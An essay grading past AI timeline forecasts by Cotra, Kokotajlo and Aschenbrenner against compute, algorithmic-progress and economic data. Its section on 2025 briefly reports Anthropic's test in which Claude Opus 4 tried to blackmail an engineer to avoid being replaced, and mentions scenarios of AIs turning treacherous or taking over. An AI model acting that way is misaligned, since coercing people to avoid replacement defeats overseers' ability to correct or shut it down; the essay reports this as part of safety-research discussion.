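| Computing per dollar | Fairly close, in Alexander's view | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Also grew |
| Real compute (the three inputs above, multiplied) | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (real compute × algorithmic progress) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The 2.8 is simply 3.6 divided by 1.3.

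GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP, and a requirement near the middle of Cotra's range is about 10³⁵, so in 2020 developers had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross:

- At 3.6 times a year, they cover 0.556 OOMs a year. 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years, which gives 2042.
- At 10.7 times a year, they cover 1.03 OOMs a year. 12 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 12 years, which gives 2032.

Correcting only algorithmic progress raises growth to 8.3 times a year and gives a forecast of 2033. On these figures, that one input accounts for most of the ten-year difference.

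By Crox's own figures, algorithmic progress explains only about half of the shortfall, and the model's slow growth in real compute explains the other half. He puts growth in Davidson's original version at about 2.5 times a year, compared with about 12 times in Epoch AI's data, where real compute alone grows four- to fivefold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also imply growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives her median of 2050. Cotra assumed that spending would jump until 2025 and then grow much more slowly, so her forecast for 2025 could be accurate even though her long-run growth rate was well below the trend.

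The new growth rates move the date in Davidson's model from about 2040, where Crox started, to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from a second change, which Crox admitted was more debatable, although Alexander credits the whole shift to Epoch AI's numbers. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Extrapolating from their size, he cut the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. Together, the changes give late 2028, and his mean across several scenarios is 2030. Accepting the growth figures but not the 2.5% guess leaves the date closer to 2034.

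### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year.

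Cotra then slowed this to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a clear benchmark like image classification, but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree, and said some would want to adjust in the other direction. Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the study accounts for the rest.

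The only other systematic study she knew of, by Katja Grace in 2013, mostly predated deep learning. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware in fields such as chess and logic problems.

Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while models at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve. This is probably right but incomplete. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* examined a hundred vision models on ImageNet, the same set of images, and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. Six models were probably also too few. A fixed set of images also hides any gain from better training data, which counts towards the usual measure of algorithmic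 progress, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, or gains of about three to four times a year. Some estimates are far higher, such as the one in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, but a critic objects that this result depends on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The 3.0 in the comparison is a reasonable middle figure, but nobody has measured it as precisely as the number of chips.

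Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress look even less accurate than her assumed rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped the gain by 2100 at a thousandfold. If algorithms improved threefold each year, researchers would reach that cap in 6.3 years, around the end of 2026.

### Objections from the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a machine that works differently would need, and that new kinds of AI would make the calculation obsolete long before 2050. In his critique, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress and "isn't very sensitive" to it, in the paraphrase of Alexander's 2022 explainer. That reply was wrong, because algorithmic progress turned out to be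 the input that mattered most.

Whether the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has arrived depends on what counts. Alexander thinks it hasn't, because most gains since 2020 came from more compute and measurable improvements in efficiency. The main exception is the reasoning models of 2024, which do more computing before they answer. Alexander treats them as a kink in the trend, while Yudkowsky's defenders say they are the sort of change he had in mind. Yudkowsky's better argument for expecting AGI before 2050 was that either deep learning would reach it by then, or people would look for another method and find it. But he gave no date of his own, and said that any such estimate would put AGI 30 years away until almost the moment it came.

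Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the model as a way to narrow the range of plausible dates. The model has held up better than the view that AGI was centuries away, but it has been a poor guide to how soon AGI might come, since it gave only an 8% chance of AGI by 2030, the average date in Crox's update.

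The blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that the model was an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law would continue. That hasn't been the problem so far, since developers got most of their extra compute by spending more. Almost as an aside, Nostalgebraist also made the best criticism anyone offered at the time, that the algorithmic forecast came from one paper on image classifiers and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

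Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concluded in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and the price of computing. With two more years of data than Cotra, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The calculation above supports him, since the date moves from 2042 to 2033 as algorithmic progress rises from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year. If Cotra had used that range, the model would have put much more probability on the early 2030s, and she would have seen which input deserved more of her time.

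### The argument over Alexander's defence

In a 2026 article, Alexander partly defends Cotra's model. He concedes that her date was about twenty years too late but thinks she was right about how AI would progress, and he finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs produces a sensible forecast. Critics replied that he gives too much credit to a failed method.

Some critics pointed to the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computation comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date by itself. The critics say absurd estimates are a reason to distrust the others too, even if the absurd ones happen to cancel. The economist David Roodman made a related objection in April 2020, criticising the draft's "ecumenical" approach to its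 competing hypotheses (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). The evolution anchor didn't cause the late date, but Alexander can't yet show that the middle anchor is right. He cites the length of the tasks AI can now complete, which isn't the same as the length of its training examples.

Kokotajlo offered a more useful test of the model. He recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought more likely, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can yield 2030 or 2050, forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role. Both have a point, since Kokotajlo could use the spreadsheet to work out which assumptions led to AGI in 2030 but still had to judge for himself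 whether they were right.

Other critics suspected that Cotra settled on 2050 because it was a respectable answer, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. As evidence that her inputs were flexible, they cite her 2022 revision, which moved her median to 2040 before ChatGPT came out. In it, Cotra raised her estimate of how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025 about tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a half to a third of the listed rental prices, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. She also said that most of her changes came from further thought and conversation, not from events.

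Alexander replied that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, and that even rounding its result up would have left the date much too late. The arithmetic mostly supports him, since using the study's 16-month halving time unchanged moves the date only from 2042 to 2038. Nobody can rule out social pressure, but Cotra published her source, her adjustment and her doubts, which is how Nostalgebraist found the weak point. She has since made shorter-range forecasts, including a set for 2026.

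### Verdicts by kind of claim

| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cotra: the largest training run of 2025 uses about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Right |
| Compute | Cotra: the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 | Too fast |
| Compute | Cotra: algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years | Too slow |
| Compute | Cotra and Davidson: effective compute grows about 3.6 times a year | Too slow |
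| Capability | Cotra: models trained on short tasks become useful for coding, customer service and research assistance | Right |
| Capability | Yudkowsky: a new kind of AI makes the calculation obsolete | Too vague to grade |
| Capability | Davidson: AGI by 2043 (median) | Not yet due |
| Capability | Crox: AI can automate the whole economy by about 2030 | Not yet due |
| Economy | Cotra: transformative AI by about 2050 (median) | Not yet due |

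## "What 2026 Looks Like": a year-by-year story written in 2021

Cotra's model estimated when transformative AI would arrive but didn't describe the years before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to describe them in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of AI from 2022 to 2026 written as though it had already happened. He published it in August 2021, almost sixteen months before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field had talked to a language model. OpenAI hired him about a year after he published it.

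### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic 2022 he could think of, then the most realistic 2023 that could follow from it, and so on to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual way of writing stories, in which the author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it. He also thought that people arguing over abstractions such as "fast takeoff" would understand each other better if they wrote down what they expected to see.

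He assumed that the cost of training would fall about 50% faster than Cotra had forecast. Much of the rest was guesswork. He admitted that he often wrote something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

*What 2026 looks like* ends in 2026, but in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. He described the draft in a December 2022 comment under the story, and said that his median date for AGI had been around 2029 when he wrote it. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI decades later had found the years to 2026 reasonable without noticing where the story was heading.

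### 2022 and 2023: chatbots and revenue

In the story's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. The big AI companies have models trained on images as well as text, and have turned some of them into chatbots that are "fun to talk to but erratic". This describes well how people received ChatGPT at the end of that year. The story has the technology arriving slightly too early, since ChatGPT could handle only text and GPT-4 didn't come out until March 2023. That December, Kokotajlo conceded that he had expected the public models to be somewhat better by then.

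In the story, by 2023 the hype is "insane", investors are pouring money into startups whose products mostly don't work yet, and revenue is high enough to pay back the cost of training within about a year. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, points out that OpenAI ended 2023 with annualised revenue of over $2 billion. GPT-4 had cost somewhat more than $100 million to train, so the prediction about revenue was right for the final training run, though it would have been wrong for the whole cost of developing models, because experiments use far more computing. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, more than its revenue that year.

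A smaller prediction also came true on time. In the story, AI safety researchers start building an AI in 2023 to automate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because examining neurons one by one is tedious. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in GPT-2.

Kokotajlo was further off about the length of training runs. He thought the largest runs in 2023 would take a year, but GPT-4's took about three months, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the longest runs to reach nine months until around 2027. He also wrote that self-driving cars didn't seem to be coming any time soon. Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2023, and by the spring of 2025 they were giving more than 250,000 rides a week.

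### 2024: the largest training run and the chip shortage

The story's most exact figure is the size of the largest training run, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo expected that record to hold in 2024 because companies would stop making models much bigger and spend their money on fine-tuning. In Epoch AI's list of large models, the largest training run at the start of 2024 was for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest estimates for models released in 2024 are about 3.8 × 10²⁵, for Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI, no model passed 10²⁶ until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025.

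Some of these estimates are rough, because Epoch AI has to infer the compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. xAI had also begun training Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before the end of 2024. The forecast is still excellent. Simply extrapolating fourfold annual growth from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, would also have come close, giving 8 × 10²⁵ for 2024. But the best-known published trend in 2021, OpenAI's tenfold annual growth, gives 3 × 10²⁷.

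Part of the reason was that companies found it hard to train anything bigger, as Kokotajlo had expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a much larger run would have tied up a company's chips for months and forced most companies to link several data centres together. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models.

The story wrongly predicted that chatbots would lose momentum in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that growth would slow because most people who wanted a chatbot would already have one. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. These user numbers are better evidence than the public mood, though one reader thought the story was right that hype would fade, and there was plenty of talk in autumn 2024 about AI progress stalling.

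In the same year of the story, the US and China are in a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists this among the story's few errors, because the US imposed its controls in late 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted that the battle would not slow overall hardware progress much, which is true of the world as a whole but probably not of China. One of China's largest AI data centres has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026).

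Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, "not because demand has slackened" but because the industry would have built lots of new factories. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer found seven new chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips that matter for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. TSMC, which makes most of those, announced its first advanced American factory in May 2020 but didn't begin volume production there until the end of 2024. Memory chips became plentiful in 2023 because demand for phones and computers slumped, the explanation Kokotajlo had ruled out.

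Kokotajlo told Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies could build factories. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress often underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that factories were one case among many and that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. Waymo's growth supports his objection more than he claimed, because self-driving cars have spread faster than his story predicted.

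### 2025: longer thinking and Diplomacy

In the story, researchers in 2025 care less about making models bigger than about making them "run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" before they answer. Kokotajlo uses "bureaucracy" to mean a set of model calls organised like an office, in which one drafts, another looks things up and a third checks the result.

This shift happened, but it began earlier and in a simpler form. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, is a single model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In the story's 2024, models write themselves a similar "stream of consciousness" of notes, but the notes tend to wander off into gibberish. Epoch AI estimates that the new training methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training compute, and that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Scaling up continued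 elsewhere, with Grok-3 and Grok 4 each using roughly ten times the 2024 record for training compute. Full bureaucracies, in which AI agents delegate work to other agents and review it, became common after reasoning models.

Kokotajlo expected AI agents to develop from game-playing systems. In his story, an AI matches human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and companies then use the same technology to build assistants. Meta's Cicero reached roughly that level in November 2022, though Kokotajlo recalls that its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI and might have exploited it if they had. Cicero had little to do with later assistants, which companies trained on maths, coding and web research.

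He also imagined that assistants would play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have roughly estimated the costs and revenue first. Processing video is expensive, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft would bring in little extra money.

The story was closer on safety research. In its version of 2025, researchers set traps to see whether AIs will do something treacherous, and some press a button to kill all humans. The press covers it, but few people are shocked, because researchers can also contrive situations in which the AIs behave well. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a test set in a fictional office, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The report led to much the same argument over how much a contrived test can prove.

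Kokotajlo was much too cautious about the cost of training. He thought a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025, with a tenfold saving from cheaper computing and another from better algorithms. At the yearly rates that Epoch AI measured, the two savings over five years are:

- Cheaper computing: between 1.35⁵ ≈ 4.5 and 1.6⁵ ≈ 10
- Better algorithms: 3⁵ ≈ 240

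Together they bring the cost below $1 million. Like Cotra, he was about right on hardware and far too low on algorithms.

### 2026: assistants and a new shortage

The story's 2026 section begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." In it, assistants do serious paid work and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. Assistants were doing such work by 2026, but chatbots spread faster than the story predicted. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. The story's examples also look modest now. Its assistants order toothpaste and check the tone of cover letters, while by late 2026 the most useful agents were writing software and often finished jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Spicer had already noticed in 2025 that Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

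In the story, stock markets are "going crazy" over AI products, but world economic growth has not accelerated. Kokotajlo told Collier that he may have underestimated AI's economic effect, but his original claim has held up better than that suggests. The world economy grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, much as it had before. Data centre construction has added to American growth, but this spending on building AI doesn't show that people produce more by using it.

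The story predicted a new chip shortage in 2026, and one did arrive, mainly in memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces it to demand for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked chips that sit next to AI processors. Samsung and SK Hynix expect the shortage to last for years despite rising investment (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Kokotajlo wrote that the shortage would come just when factories thought they had caught up with demand, but in reality they had never caught up for AI chips.

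In the story, users constantly ask chatbots about their feelings, companies adjust the answers after each embarrassment, and the chatbots end up describing their pains and pleasures and calling for a fairer world. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that people would ask and that companies wouldn't stick to having chatbots flatly deny feelings. Anthropic, for instance, avoids training its model Claude to deny having them. But the leading chatbots of 2026 don't campaign for their own interests, and Kokotajlo thinks he gave too much weight to market forces.

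### Propaganda and the split internet

Kokotajlo's biggest mistake was about politics. In the story's version of 2024, AI-written posts promote much of the political content that Americans read online, and campaigns train models on polling data to shift opinion. By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have set up a Christian internet with its own email, social network and payment system.

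No such split had happened in the West by December 2026. Americans on the right and left have some networks of their own, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but they mostly share the same email services, search engines and chatbots. AI propaganda also seems to have been on a smaller scale than in the story. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the main elections of 2024. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers would miss a subtle campaign, but propaganda on the scale Kokotajlo described would have been hard to overlook.

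Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He used to explain this by saying governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to misuse AI than he feared, but he is no longer sure of that. His better explanation is that he extrapolated from the politics of 2021. At the time, many technology companies leaned left and moderated political posts heavily, so he expected them to automate the moderation and conservatives to build their own internet in response. Instead, the companies cut back on moderation, some of their leaders backed Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter without driving away all its left-wing users.

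Persuasion is also hard to automate. To train a model to change people's minds, a company has to measure whether the model succeeded and use the result as a reward, but opinions may take months to shift. Collier adds that people rarely give up their core political beliefs. She also thinks that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, express similar views because they are trained on similar texts. In her view, xAI has had limited success in making its chatbot Grok an exception.

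Kokotajlo still thinks hidden persuasion might be as widespread as he predicted. A reader of the interview went further, arguing that he was right because flattering chatbots and recommendation algorithms shape opinion without anyone noticing. This is possible, but nobody has measured the effect, so it can't count in the forecast's favor. The split internet, unlike hidden persuasion, would have been visible to everyone if it had happened.

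### Spicer's grading

In February 2025 Spicer graded the claims for 2022 to 2024, using Arb's marks of 0 to 2 for correctness. The mean scores below follow from the yearly counts:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

Spicer's own totals include 8 partly correct and 6 wrong predictions out of 33, instead of 35, with a mean of 1.43. Neither set of counts produces that mean, and Spicer's would average 1.39. The missing two may be predictions that Spicer overlooked and an AI model found afterwards. On either count, more than half of the predictions were fully correct.

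The marks were quick judgements. They are also not fully independent, because Spicer changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* at the time. Spicer compared the result with Isaac Asimov's mean of 0.82 but called the comparison unfair, because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

The predictions were less accurate for later years, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The technical forecasts for 2025 and 2026 held up better than this overall decline suggests. Most of the clear failures in those years were predictions about propaganda.

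### Skill or luck

Scott Alexander summed up the story on Astral Codex Ten with "He got it all right", then listed the exceptions. Alexander had by then co-written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he had reason to be generous. How much credit Kokotajlo deserves also depends on what other people expected in 2021.

Kokotajlo says he mostly asked what the obvious next step would be. Once a model can predict text, its developers can train it to write useful text, which gives them a chatbot. Then they can let it make notes and search the web before it answers, and later have several copies divide up a job and check each other's work. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

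People in the field could already see some of these steps coming. Google had demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot built on a language model, in May 2021, and that December OpenAI published a model that searched the web to answer questions. Thane (2025) called the story surprisingly prescient but asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found it ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed "about right". That makes many of the technical predictions easier than they look, perhaps a 3 on Arb's scale (speculative, but on trend) instead of a 5. But Kokotajlo also argued that good forecasts usually come from paying attention to the right things before other people do, and an investor who had believed him in 2021 would have done very well.

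However, following research closely isn't enough to make a forecast accurate. One forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions* followed a particular line of research and expected it to produce, within six months, a small model that learned continually and was about as good as GPT-4, but it didn't.

Readers may also remember Kokotajlo's story because it happened to be accurate. He wrote it for a workshop, and AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two workshops where participants wrote stories of this kind, with no systematic way of choosing which futures to cover. If twenty writers each have a 5% chance of doing this well, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the workshops were small, and few people have written anything as detailed. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to find an equally detailed story from 2021 that turned out more accurate, which would be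 a fair test if there were more stories to choose from.

The hits and misses follow a pattern that luck doesn't easily explain. Asking what would happen next worked well when a few AI companies could take the next step themselves and expected to profit from it. It worked badly for the chip industry, which needed years to respond, and for politics, where the 2021 trend reversed.

### Verdicts by kind of claim

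| Kind | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The largest training run takes a whole year in 2023 | Too fast |
| Compute | The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Right |
| Compute | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong |
| Compute | Training a given model costs a hundredth as much in 2025 as in 2020 | Too slow |
| Compute | A new chip shortage in 2026 | Right |
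| Capability | Chatbots that are fun but erratic in 2022 | Right |
| Capability | No self-driving cars any time soon, as of 2023 | Too slow |
| Capability | Models that write notes to themselves still work poorly in 2024 | Too slow |
| Capability | Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger in 2025 | Right |
| Capability | AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Too slow |
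| Capability | Companies build agents by training models on games | Wrong |
| Capability | Assistants do serious paid work in 2026 | Right |
| Economy | Revenue pays back training costs within about a year in 2023 | Right |
| Economy | Growth in chatbot use slows in 2024 | Wrong |
| Economy | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | Too slow |
| Economy | No visible acceleration of world growth by 2026 | Right |
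| Politics | A chip battle between the US and China in 2024 | Too slow |
| Politics | The internet splits into separate political territories by 2026 | Wrong |
| Politics | Hidden AI persuasion shifts public opinion | Too vague to grade |

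## Situational Awareness (2024): computing, money and capabilities

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. Unlike Kokotajlo, who wrote his forecast as a year-by-year story, he extended a few trend lines to the end of 2027 and asked what AI would be able to do by then. Until OpenAI dismissed him that spring, he had worked there on a team that studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. He later ran an investment firm based on the essay's views. The essay's advice on governments, security and China depends on its central claim, that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

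### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner calls his method "counting the OOMs". In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he names three sources of progress:

- Compute: for about fifteen years, the compute used to train leading models had grown by roughly half an OOM a year, which means it tripled.
- Algorithms: better methods had added another half an OOM a year. He took this from Epoch AI's studies of image recognition and language models.
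- "Unhobbling": this is his word for training and tools that release abilities a model already has. Examples are letting a model reason step by step, giving it a web browser, and having several copies plan and criticise each other's work.

Aschenbrenner never put a number on unhobbling. He thought its gains were roughly as large as those from compute and algorithmic efficiency but hard to put on the same scale. Even so, summaries of the essay often give half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for all three.

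He then compared the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent like a remote colleague |

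Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute.

The best guess of five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a little higher than the trends imply. Two trends that each add half an OOM a year would add four OOMs in four years. The total reaches five if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, or if a company builds a $100 billion cluster (a group of chips that work together on one training run) by the end of 2027.

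To show how OOMs translate into abilities, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of the same size should produce a model that outperforms people with PhDs. With enough unhobbling, it could work alone on a project for weeks and do everything an AI researcher or engineer does, which is his definition of AGI. He expected robotics to take longer and thought regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

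The growth rate in this argument is sound. Tenfold a year is close to the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Epoch AI's data shows, and about three times Cotra's figure. Aschenbrenner also used Epoch AI's data, so the agreement isn't independent, but he avoided the low growth estimate that was the main reason Cotra's date was too late.

### From compute to ability

The step from compute to ability is much weaker. Researchers have measured how a model's predictions of text, and its scores on some coding problems, improve as effective compute grows, but nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude of compute separate a high-school student from a researcher. Aschenbrenner assumed that each equal number of orders of magnitude advances a model by an equal stretch of education, and he admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". In the August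 2024 Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

An exam score also means something different for a model than for a person. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their own tests, but by Aschenbrenner's account it had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and could do only short tasks. He relied on unhobbling to close this gap and turn a chatbot into a colleague, but he didn't quantify this part of his argument.

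He came closest to giving a number when he discussed thinking time. Models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and he estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thought, while several million would be equivalent to months. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computing during play had replaced about 1 OOM of training. If the same held for language models, four OOMs more thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

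One board game is weak evidence for that exchange rate, but Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months after the essay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay, credits him with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist. This is a little generous, because he had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and in 2021 Kokotajlo had already described models that run for longer before answering.

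A newsletter's *Retrospective Book Review*, written in autumn 2025, raises the question of whether Aschenbrenner would be right if AI made the predicted jump by 2027 but only through unhobbling. GPT-4.5, a much larger base model, had disappointed the reviewer, while the reasoning model o3 seemed at least as big an advance as GPT-4 had been. In that case, Aschenbrenner would be right about the outcome, which is what matters to someone planning a career. But his method would deserve less trust for the next forecast, because gains from unhobbling have no agreed unit and so can't be counted in OOMs.

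### Delisle's audit

In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked the essay against public data. Aschenbrenner's tables give figures for every second year, so Delisle worked out the implied values in between. Aschenbrenner and Delisle both count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that most AI companies were using in 2024.

| Line | Trend for mid-2025 | Delisle's finding |
|---|---|---|
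| AI investment | About $300 billion a year | About $320 billion planned by four large companies |
| AI chips made | 15–20 million a year | 12–16 million |
| Electricity for AI, as a share of US supply | About 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000–150,000 |
| Power of that cluster | 0.3 gigawatts | About 0.15 gigawatts |
| Annualised AI revenue of the leading company | $10 billion by early 2025, $20–40 billion by December | Microsoft at $13 billion in January, OpenAI at $10 billion in June |

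Investment, chips and power were therefore close to the trend, but the largest cluster was only a third to a half of the size the trend implied, and revenue was growing more slowly than Aschenbrenner had expected. Individual models fell on both sides of the trend line for compute, with Grok-3 about 0.4 orders of magnitude above it and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth about 0.8 below. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the overall pace.

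Some of his inputs are weak evidence. The $320 billion was those companies' total capital spending, some of which had nothing to do with AI. The electricity figure combines actual consumption with contracts for power that would arrive as late as 2027.

Delisle's estimate for algorithms uses the wrong time period. He multiplied the published savings from better training methods, model designs and data, and got a total gain of between 3.6 and 11 times since GPT-4. He spread this gain over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, but GPT-4 had come out 27 months earlier. Over 27 months, the same gain works out to 0.25 to 0.46 OOMs a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. One commenter also warned that AI companies rarely adopt the new training methods that promise big savings.

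Delisle's figure for unhobbling, 0.56 OOMs a year, is his weakest, as he acknowledged. He treated a rise in test scores as if it were a rise in compute. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, which he recorded as a 4.5-fold gain. On that measure, a model that started at 50% could never gain more than twofold, however much it improved.

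Another error made Aschenbrenner's forecast look less accurate than it was. Delisle put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced chip production at 6–7%, when the trend called for a share in the mid-teens. He had divided 688,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, by an annual total of at least 10 million. Aschenbrenner had estimated TSMC's advanced capacity at 400,000 wafers a month, or 4.8 million a year, which makes the share 14%, in line with the trend.

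### Clusters, spending and power in 2026

The largest cluster has since caught up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and xAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful of 2026, at 1.4 million. Aschenbrenner's chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* had forecast about a million, using a gigawatt of power. By his rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 would need 1.4 gigawatts, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so the true figure is probably closer to one gigawatt. The 2025 shortfall is weak evidence about the long-run trend, because clusters grow in jumps when companies switch on new buildings.

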